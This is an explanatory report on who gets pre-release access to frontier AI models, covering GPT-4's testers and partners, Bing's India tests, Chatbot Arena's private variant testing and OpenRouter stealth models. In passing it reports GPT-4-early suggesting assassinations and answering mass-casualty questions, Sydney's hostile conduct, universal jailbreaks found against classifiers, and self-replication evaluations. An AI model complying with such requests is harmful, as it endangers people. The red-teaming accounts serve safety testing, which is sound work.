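# Early access to frontier AI models: who sees new capabilities before public release

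## What early access is and who gets it

Early access is permission for someone outside an AI developer to use a model before the developer releases it to the public. A model here is a large computer system, trained on text, code and images, that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all give early access to some outsiders, from small software firms to government laboratories.

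People with early access learn what a model can do days, weeks or months before everyone else. That knowledge can be valuable, since a new model may find security flaws or do paid work that the last one could not. The developer mostly decides who gets early access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, use the term "access groups" for sets of people to whom a developer might give access on different terms. They warn that careless access could give hazardous abilities to people who would misuse them, while overly tight access could delay safety research and limit the benefits to a select few.

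### From training to general availability

A developer trains a model over weeks or months and saves copies, called checkpoints or snapshots, along the way. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and the developer builds further safeguards around it, such as filters and monitoring. Development ends gradually, and people start using the model well before it is finished.

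A developer's own staff get access to a new model first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts this internal period at weeks or months. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. A company may also keep a model in-house for its whole life, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

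Outside testing tends to overlap with internal use. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 external red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had access for several months to snapshots from various stages of training, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups run safety assessments during training as a general practice, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

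Next there may be a limited preview, in which the developer announces the model but only selected organisations can use it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, to about 20 partners with US government approval, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). Other models skip this stage and go more or less straight from private testing to general availability, when any customer can use them.

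AI companies loosely borrow the software industry's older names for these stages, so the name of a stage is a poor guide to who is in it. Google Cloud, Google's business computing arm, defines early access as a closed, invitation-only test of something that may never be released. An alpha goes to a limited set of customers and a beta to a broader one, and each usually lasts about six months. In *And then there were two* (2020), Google Cloud cut its four stages to "preview" and general availability, though it still publishes definitions of the old ones. A single clause of OpenAI's *Service terms* covers whatever the company offers "on an alpha, preview, early access, or beta basis", without distinguishing between them.

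### The groups, and what the developer wants from each

Business customers build products on top of a model, so they have good reason to look for its faults. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes a small group of them who received a pre-production version of Claude Opus 4.6 days before release and tried it on their real workloads. Anthropic says their reports shape the version it ships. The company also gets endorsements, some of which it printed in the same article, and customers who are ready to switch on launch day. The endorsements are weaker evidence than the bug reports because a firm that wants another invitation has some reason to praise the model in public.

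Developers use external evaluators, organisations that test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, to get safety evidence that does not come from the developers' own staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several ways it does this. Some organisations test early checkpoints with their own methods; for GPT-5 they looked at offensive hacking, laboratory biology and deception, among other things. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI instead asked outsiders to criticise its methods, because few organisations other than the big developers could have run the experiments themselves. OpenAI also has subject specialists try realistic tasks and judge how much the model would help a novice. Arrangements differ in how much of a model's workings evaluators can see and whether they get a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI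 offers to pay all of them, whatever they find, but some decline.

Developers invite most evaluators. In December 2024, though, OpenAI let safety researchers apply for early access to its next models, with a deadline of 10 January 2025. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI asked applicants for new tests and for controlled demonstrations of serious harm, preferably of kinds that widely used models could not yet cause.

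Security teams can use a model immediately. If it is good at finding software flaws, defenders want to find and patch those flaws before attackers have anything similar, and a developer that hopes to sell the model widely wants the patches in place before doing so. Anthropic followed this reasoning in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Governments bring expertise that companies may lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, thinks outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do much of this work. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI gave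 both bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found ways round the filters, including "universal jailbreaks", which work against a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

A developer also earns official goodwill by cooperating, although it sometimes has little choice. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request, it said it did not want this kind of vetting to become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

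Journalists, academics and popular writers on AI sometimes get a few days to review a model before launch, so that informed articles appear when it comes out. Members of the public can also test a model early without knowing whose it is. Developers have put unreleased models, under invented names, on comparison websites where visitors vote for the better of two answers. This gives developers many verdicts from people who have no relationship with them to protect.

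These groups overlap. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. Constantin adds that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is both a major customer and a paid evaluator. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

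### What testers agree to

The developers promise very little about whether a pre-release model will work. OpenAI provides pre-release services "as-is", with no warranty that they will run without interruption, keep a customer's data safe or ever reach general availability. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* contain the same phrase and limit the company's liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous twelve months, whichever is less. Under its agreement for testers of pre-release products, Google Cloud offers no technical support and requires testers to cover Google's costs if their use of a product leads to a legal claim.

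Developers can also withdraw access. Google accepts testers at its "sole discretion" and can suspend them at any time, with an explanation only if that is reasonably practicable. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), which applied to the safety researchers who volunteered that winter, allowed the company to read their prompts and cut them off without notice. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend or end its trusted access programmes, which give approved customers models or features that others cannot use. Each programme's terms set how much notice, "if any", customers get.

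Google and its testers must keep each other's information confidential, and when the arrangement ends, Google can require testers to return or destroy its material. By default, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* also forbid customers from using a preview commercially or showing its output to third parties. But on its main AI platform for businesses, Google lifts both restrictions for a long list of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a company may be running its business on a model Google still classes as a preview.

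Limits on publication matter most for external evaluators, because they are given access to produce findings. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with them. An evaluator may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves it in writing, and may not reveal confidential information without permission. That information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and anything the evaluator discovered by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public cannot use that version or snapshot on the proposed date of publication.

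Because of this last detail, an evaluator who finds something alarming in a March checkpoint may not be free to publish when the model goes on sale in May. The public gets a later version, and the March checkpoint may never be released. One of the excerpts lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but two years is a very long time in this field. In practice, OpenAI has approved a number of reports, including ones by the evaluation groups METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. It says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but outsiders have no way to know how many it did not approve.

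The excerpts also bar evaluators from using what they learn for anything except the evaluation. Business customers, by contrast, get early access partly so that they will act on what they learn and have a product ready on launch day.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between an outsider's first use of a model and its general availability. It means little until one knows how quickly the next model will arrive, so it helps to express it as a share of the release cycle:

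share of cycle = lead time ÷ interval between releases

If a developer releases a new model every sixty days, a customer with a five-day lead is ahead of its rivals for about 8 per cent of each cycle. A customer with a sixty-day lead is always ahead, as long as the same firms keep being invited, because it gets the next model on the day its rivals get the current one. A government review of thirty days, the longest that the US order of June 2026 provides for, would take half the cycle. The six months that Google gives as typical for an alpha or a beta would take three cycles, which suggests that the conventions of ordinary software fit this market badly.

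The share is only a rough measure of advantage. Different outsiders have different lead times for the same model, so there is rarely one figure for a release. Nobody can calculate the figure until the model becomes generally available, and if it never does, there is no lead time, even though some people have access and others don't. The advantage also depends on which version an outsider uses. Red teamers who spend months with half-trained snapshots may know less about the final product than a customer who has had the near-final version for a week. Which interval to divide by is also debatable. If a competing developer starts selling an equally good model in the meantime, the excluded firms can buy that one, and the lead is worth less than the formula implies.

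### Three information asymmetries

An information asymmetry exists when one side knows something that matters to the other and that the other cannot easily find out. Early access creates some of these asymmetries and narrows others.

Before any early access begins, there is already a model access gap, the difference between the models that a developer's staff can use and those that outsiders can use. Staff get models earlier, and they also get different versions. They often have "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that developers may let internal systems read private code or launch training runs, permissions that no outside customer gets. The gap could keep growing if the private models speed up the work of building the next ones. Anthropic has reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with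 Mythos Preview, a figure that Charnock and colleagues cite. Some researchers expect the gap to widen. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. This is a forecast from a small group, though its members know the industry.

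When a developer chooses which firms get early access, it creates an asymmetry between them and their rivals. A firm with early access can redesign its product while a competitor may not know that the model exists. Kembery and colleagues warn that selective sharing can let some groups benefit more than others, and they want developers to publish policies with clear criteria for extending access, withdrawing it or not releasing a model. The practical value of a head start depends on what share of the cycle it covers, and on whether the firm learned anything that its rivals could not learn within a few hours of using the model.

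The remaining pair is private firms and public authorities. Officials are responsible for the safety of banks, hospitals and power grids, yet a company may know for weeks that a model can break into such systems before it tells those officials. The law has begun to address this. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what developers must disclose about the internal deployments. Governments can also have the advantage, when they test a model with classified knowledge or approve the list of customers. Public authorities also differ in what they know, and a finance ministry in another country may have to learn from the newspapers what the US government already knows about an American model.

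## GPT-4, 2022 to 2023: partners and testers months ahead of the public

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, when some outsiders had already been using it for more than six months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model finished training in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. At least one business customer also got access in August. Anyone who started that month had the model 195 to 225 days before its public release.

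When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with an older model, GPT-3.5, the first testers had already been using GPT-4 for about three months. GPT-4 launched 104 days after ChatGPT, so the earliest testers' lead over the public was about twice the gap between the two launches.

Fortune (2023) reported in launch week that OpenAI had spent about six months before release tuning GPT-4 for safety and ease of use. OpenAI distinguishes "GPT-4-early", a version trained to follow instructions but with minimal safety measures, from "GPT-4-launch", the version it released. Most early testers therefore used a version that the public never had.

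### Microsoft's researchers and Bing

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and licensed its models for its own products. But only a few Microsoft teams could see the models' inner workings, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Lokmat Times.

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research experimented with a text-only version of GPT-4 from the autumn of 2022, and published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* eight days after the launch. They distrusted standard benchmarks because they couldn't see the model's training data to check whether it included the questions. So they invented tasks that were unlikely to be in the data. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They repeated the unicorn request over about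 a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings became more detailed.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the breadth of human abilities. The paper was widely read. Early access had given them a head start of several months on every other academic group, but it also made their work hard to check, because they had tested a version that OpenAI never released. They acknowledged that the final version might answer differently. Readers also had to consider that they worked for OpenAI's largest investor.

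Microsoft gave some members of the public GPT-4 up to 35 days early through its search engine, Bing, without telling them which model it used. On 7 February 2023 it opened a new Bing with a built-in chatbot to a limited set of users, but it did not confirm that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 until 14 March. The chatbot could behave very strangely. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching on the unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

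### Launch partners and well-connected individuals

OpenAI also let a few organisations build products in private, so that they could announce them on launch day. OpenAI contacted Khan Academy, an American education charity, in the summer of 2022, and the charity built Khanmigo, a tutor meant to lead pupils towards an answer without giving it to them. Duolingo, the language-learning company, added role-play conversations and explanations of mistakes to a new, more expensive subscription. Morgan Stanley, the bank, worked on an assistant that helps its financial advisers search its internal research.

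GPT-4 became generally available on 14 March, when anyone who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus could use it. But other companies, including these firms' rivals, had to join a waiting list to build GPT-4 into their own software, and OpenAI did not open the model to all paying developers until July. A competitor of Khan Academy's could have been most of a year behind. The wait was even longer for GPT-4's ability to interpret pictures. At launch OpenAI shared this with only one partner, Be My Eyes, whose app helps blind people by describing what their phone camera shows. Ordinary subscribers began to get it in late September 2023.

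A few individuals had early access because of who they were. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wrote a week after the launch that in mid-2022 he had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high-school students. He expected this to take two or three years. In September the company showed him GPT-4 answering 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. He called it one of the most important demonstrations of his life, though OpenAI's own results suggest that the exam was a poor measure of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 got the top mark of 5 and GPT-3.5 got a 4.

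LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman used GPT-4 for months and wrote a book with it, *Impromptu*, which came out the week the model launched. He sat on OpenAI's board until early March 2023, so at least one board member had used the model before its public release.

| Who | First known use | Lead before 14 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in OpenAI's private preview | August 2022 | 195 to 225 days |
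| Expert testers | August 2022 onwards | up to 225 days, less for later recruits |
| Khan Academy | second half of 2022 | about half a year |
| Microsoft Research | autumn 2022 | about five months |
| First users of the new Bing | 7 February 2023 | 35 days |

### The expert testers

OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to look for dangers. It sought expertise in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, hacking, disinformation, law, education, healthcare and other fields. The experts worked in several rounds, first on GPT-4-early and then on versions with some safety measures in place.

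Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester and one of the testers, told the Financial Times (*OpenAI's red team*, 2023) that he had used GPT-4, connected to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. Other testers concluded that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. OpenAI judged it not vastly better at hacking than earlier models, though it could make some steps of an attack cheaper. The company says the experts' early findings prompted safety research and further rounds of testing. It also published pairs of answers in which GPT-4-early helps with a request, such as how to launder money undetected, and GPT-4-launch refuses.

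The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. But OpenAI had not let the center try fine-tuning, which might have brought out more ability. The center also tested a weaker model than the one that went on sale. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements, such as a longer memory for text, that bore on some of the limits the center had found.

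What testers learned also depended on how much time they spent. Lauren Kahn, one of the experts, spent about ten hours with the model, mostly on the version without safety training (Gaulkin, 2023, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*). Aviv Ovadya, another tester, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023) that this kind of testing had to go further. OpenAI called the exercise useful but not comprehensive. It said its choice of testers favoured highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably also the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

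### Nathan Labenz and the board

The fullest account of the period by a tester is Nathan Labenz's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. His company, Waymark, which makes marketing videos, had been an OpenAI customer for at least a year. One evening in August 2022, OpenAI emailed him access to an unnamed new model and encouraged him to look beyond his existing uses. Within hours he was using it instead of a search engine, and he thought it was an immediate threat to Google.

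In a customer interview soon afterwards, OpenAI's staff asked Labenz whether the model might be useful for knowledge work. They weren't sure, because earlier models had not been good enough. Labenz had already decided he would rather consult it than a doctor. He now thinks most of the staff weren't yet in the habit of using AI in their own work. If he is right, a customer with a few days' experience understood some uses of the model better than people at OpenAI did. But Labenz was excitable, and also told OpenAI that for more than 80 per cent of people it had created "Superintelligence".

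He asked to join the safety testing and says he spent two months on it, unpaid, at 80 hours a week. That would be nearly 700 hours, compared with Kahn's ten. He found that the model approached expert performance on many routine tasks but made no real discoveries. It also tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version it expected to refuse such requests, but that version still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

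Labenz thought the testing was poorly run. He counted about 30 participants, perhaps half of them engaged, and says OpenAI gave them little guidance and no launch date. He told the company that he supported releasing GPT-4, but that OpenAI did not have the model under control and the next one might be too dangerous to release. He says he asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for the launch, and staff would not tell him.

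Labenz went to a member of OpenAI's board, which controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Labenz, this director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but still hadn't used it more than two months after he got access as a customer. A fellow tester then told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations, and the company removed Labenz from the project for talking to outsiders. He says the director looked into the matter and wrote back that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would take it from there.

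Material from OpenAI confirms parts of Labenz's account. It names him among the testers, gives dates consistent with his, and includes examples of GPT-4-early complying with appalling requests. Its figure of more than 50 experts is higher than his count, but it covers the whole project and he left after about two months. Labenz is the only source for the conversation with the director, the reason for his removal and her reply. According to 80,000 Hours, he first told the story publicly on 22 November 2023, five days after the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Labenz doubts that he had anything to do with the dismissal.

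The story is plausible, and it shows that early access has little to do with responsibility. A director who never asks for access relies on a description from management, which wants to launch the model. But other directors knew about the model. Altman and two other senior OpenAI employees were on the board, and Hoffman, also a director, was writing a book with GPT-4. Labenz described a gap between directors who used the model and at least one who did not. That director told him she was confident she could get access if she wanted it.

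The testers also knew little about one another. Labenz learned only later that Microsoft's researchers had been studying the same model, and says he probably wouldn't have worked nearly as hard if he had known. The friends he consulted in AI safety research had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do. He then kept quiet for a year, partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI.

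### The tests in India

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained online about a hostile Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. Journalists found the complaint after Roose's conversation in February, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing, Fortune reported. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing chatbots based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. If the chatbot in the complaint was running on GPT-4, ordinary people in India had access to the model at least 111 days before its launch.

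Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some colleagues believed Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and applied them to GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval for the tests. He said the board learned of them through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

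Microsoft at first denied the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, also said that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023. In a statement for the same article, which the NZ Herald republished, OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms without mentioning India. Microsoft then changed its position. In a letter to Altman that August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024), citing the New York Times, wrote that the company had admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval. They asked OpenAI to list every time its products had bypassed safety procedures.

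According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about the tests. The summary also says that he told directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, a director, later learned it had approved only one. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that another director, Tasha McCauley, heard of "the breach" in India from an employee who took her aside after a meeting. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the New Yorker passage, along with a remark by Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

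Microsoft's admission makes the main claim fairly secure, and these accounts make it likely that some directors learned of the tests late and from someone other than Altman. They also give some support to Labenz's description of the board as under-informed, though none confirms his own conversation. It is still unclear how many people in India used the model, for how long, and whether the user who complained in November was one of them. These users had not agreed to test the model and did not get the briefing that OpenAI's chosen experts got.

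### After GPT-4

OpenAI widened its pool of expert testers. It told the OECD that those for GPT-4o came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. Testers still got months of early access, but business customers got less than before, often only days, as with Claude Opus 4.6. Developers were now releasing models so often that a model would have lost its lead before a seven-month preview ended.

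Some early-access leads grew again in 2026, as with Claude Mythos Preview, but its developer announced the model and its restrictions together. Software firms without access could at least ask for it or prepare for its effects. In the autumn of 2022, Khan Academy's competitors had no way of knowing there was a model they could request.

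## Unreleased models tested in public without their real names

Since GPT-4, developers have also tested unreleased models on public websites that almost anyone can use. Each model appears under an invented name, and its developer learns what visitors think of it before revealing who made it.

### How Chatbot Arena works

The best-known of these websites is Chatbot Arena, which researchers from several universities launched in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings.

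Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors that meet in pairs. Each AI model i has a strength βi, and the chance that it beats model j is:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βj − βi))

Arena estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes, then rescales them into chess-style ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. The method can compare two models that have never been paired, as long as they have opponents in common.

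Some of the models are unreleased, and visitors see only a codename for them even after voting. OpenAI tested GPT-5 as "summit", and Google tested an image model as "Nano Banana", according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a test continues until the rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then gives the developer the result privately and removes the model from the site. Only a fifth of contests must be between two public models, so up to four in five could include an unreleased one.

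Visitors learn little about an unreleased model because Arena picks new models after every vote. Nobody can test "summit" for an afternoon, the way Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4. The developer gets the model's rating, and Arena also shares conversations, with personal details removed, to help the developer improve the model.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing had distorted Arena's rankings. Their data covered about 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models.

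Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the researchers had to look for them on the site. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 contests, asking each model who had made it. If an anonymous model's answers consistently named one company, they attributed the model to that company. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka, and none from university laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

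These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. The three months also fell just before Meta's launch, so the study may have covered Meta's busiest period and a quiet one for other companies. But *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Arena confirmed it had helped Meta test models before Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. The most-shown model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3 per cent for Reka's. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2 per cent of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which are free to download, shared 29.7 per cent. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

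The contests also produce useful training data, because people often ask the same things. Of the requests Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came up again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training data. On 500 difficult requests from Arena users, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of comparisons with a Meta model of similar size. Their scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so they had got better at Arena's questions without becoming better informed. Arena objected that another AI model had judged the answers, which does limit what the experiment can show about human votes.

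### Why the best of many scores is too high

A developer that tests 27 variants can release the one with the highest score, and the public never sees the other 26 scores. Even if all 27 are equally good, the highest score will probably overstate the released model's quality, because scores vary by chance.

Suppose every variant has a true rating of 1,200, and each test is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A developer that tests one variant will score 1,200 on average. If it tests two and publishes the higher score, it gets 1,190 only when both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it gets 1,210, so the average is 1,205. With ten variants, every test comes out low less than one time in a thousand, so the published score is almost always 1,210, even though each variant's true rating is still 1,200.

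Real errors vary in size, so the exaggeration keeps growing, though more and more slowly. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equal variants will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues prove the general result, which is that for any two or more scores with some random variation:

E[highest of N scores] > E[any one score]

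where E means the average over many repetitions. The Bradley-Terry method assumes an unbiased sample of results, and a score that a developer has picked for being high is not one.

Cohere also ran a test on the live Arena site, submitting two copies of one of its models without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different release candidates of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

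### What Arena replied and what it changed

Arena answered that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't rebut the argument, because random variation within those margins gives a developer lucky scores to choose from. Arena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that the best of 20 variants would score about 50 points above the average, but the result depended on how much they assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in.

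With thousands of votes, the errors are smaller than in the example above, so eleven points is a plausible gain from luck alone. That could still move a model up a place or two where scores are close. But new votes correct only for luck. If a developer picks the variant that best suits Arena's voters, the model's advantage on Arena will last, whether or not it is any better at other work. The Decoder reported that Arena called helping models to suit millions of people's preferences "a positive thing".

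Llama 4 is a good reason to be more concerned about this kind of testing. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena leaderboard, but Meta had submitted a different version from the one it released to the public. People who tried the public version couldn't see why it ranked so high. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Arena then added the public version to the site and promised to revise its rules.

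On fairness, Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied having an unstated policy, saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The passage from those rules that Willison (2024) quoted that April does say developers can test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena also promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants, so it seems to have accepted that they weren't clear on this; a small laboratory could have read them and assumed it could test only one.

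LMArena (2025) included that statement in the revised rules it published on 27 May. The rules also introduced a "provisional" label for the score of any model whose developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label stayed until 2,000 people had voted on the released model. Arena promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the leaderboard. By April 2026 it was labelling every score from an anonymous test "preliminary" until enough new votes came in, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A developer that wanted a score on the leaderboard shortly before release also had to confirm in writing that the tested model was the one it would release.

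These changes deal fairly well with lucky scores and swapped models. However, Arena rejected the researchers' requests for a fixed limit on private tests and for publication of every variant's score. According to TechCrunch, Arena said that showing scores for unreleased models made "no sense". So the public still can't tell how many attempts a company needed before its model came top. Arena also earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the AI developers it ranks, which gives it a reason not to publish their failures.

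### Stealth models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives programmers access to many developers' models through a single connection. In April 2025 it began offering free, anonymous models for short periods, which it calls stealth models. Many have "Alpha" in their names, though any OpenRouter user can try them. Unlike Arena's visitors, these users can choose the model and work with it for days on their own projects.

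| Codename | First offered | Developer and model | Days before the developer was known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | 3 April 2025 | OpenAI, early GPT-4.1 | 11 |
| Optimus Alpha | 10 April 2025 | OpenAI, early GPT-4.1 | 4 |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | Xiaomi, early MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 |

Quasar Alpha was the first unreleased model that OpenRouter opened to all its users. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes how OpenRouter's staff spent about a day disguising it. They rewrote the error messages and changed the identification codes on replies because both would have pointed to OpenAI. Some users still identified OpenAI from how the model split text into tokens, the word fragments that models process. 16x Prompt, a software firm, found that another test version, Optimus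 Alpha, was closer to the released GPT-4.1, so people who had tested only Quasar Alpha had learned about a version that OpenAI didn't ship.

Many users wrongly thought Hunter Alpha was the next model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap models had caused a fall in technology shares the year before. The chatbot's description of itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese", in tests for Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, encouraged the idea. A week after the model appeared, Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, said it was an "early internal test build" of its own model, as RTHK (2026) reported. By then users had put more than a trillion tokens through it, according to TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*. Xiaomi had known throughout that the model was not DeepSeek's. It also knew what other builds it had made and how this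 one compared with them, which users could not learn by testing it on OpenRouter.

Outsiders came closer to identifying the maker of Ox Alpha. A programmer known as unclecode sent the model nine technical probes, and six of the results matched GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released days earlier. He warned that this was evidence of shared infrastructure and didn't prove who had made the model. Others suspected Xiaomi again. People were also unsure how good Ox Alpha was. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that it scored above 80 per cent when a developer tried it on ten programming tasks, against 65 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When he ran the full set, Ox Alpha was roughly level with a medium setting of GPT-5.6 Sol.

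Z.ai released Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August, and the company's shares rose more than 12 per cent in Hong Kong, according to Observatorio Global's *Zhipu AI shares jump*. Anyone could have tested the model before then, but only people who knew who had made it could have been sure which company's shares to buy.

### What happened to users' prompts

Stealth models are free, but the developer can usually see what people type. OpenRouter's *"Stealth" model* (2025) warned that both OpenRouter and the developer would log every prompt and answer for Quasar Alpha. A week later, OpenRouter said that only the developer would log prompts and answers for Optimus Alpha. Hunter Alpha's developer also logged prompts.

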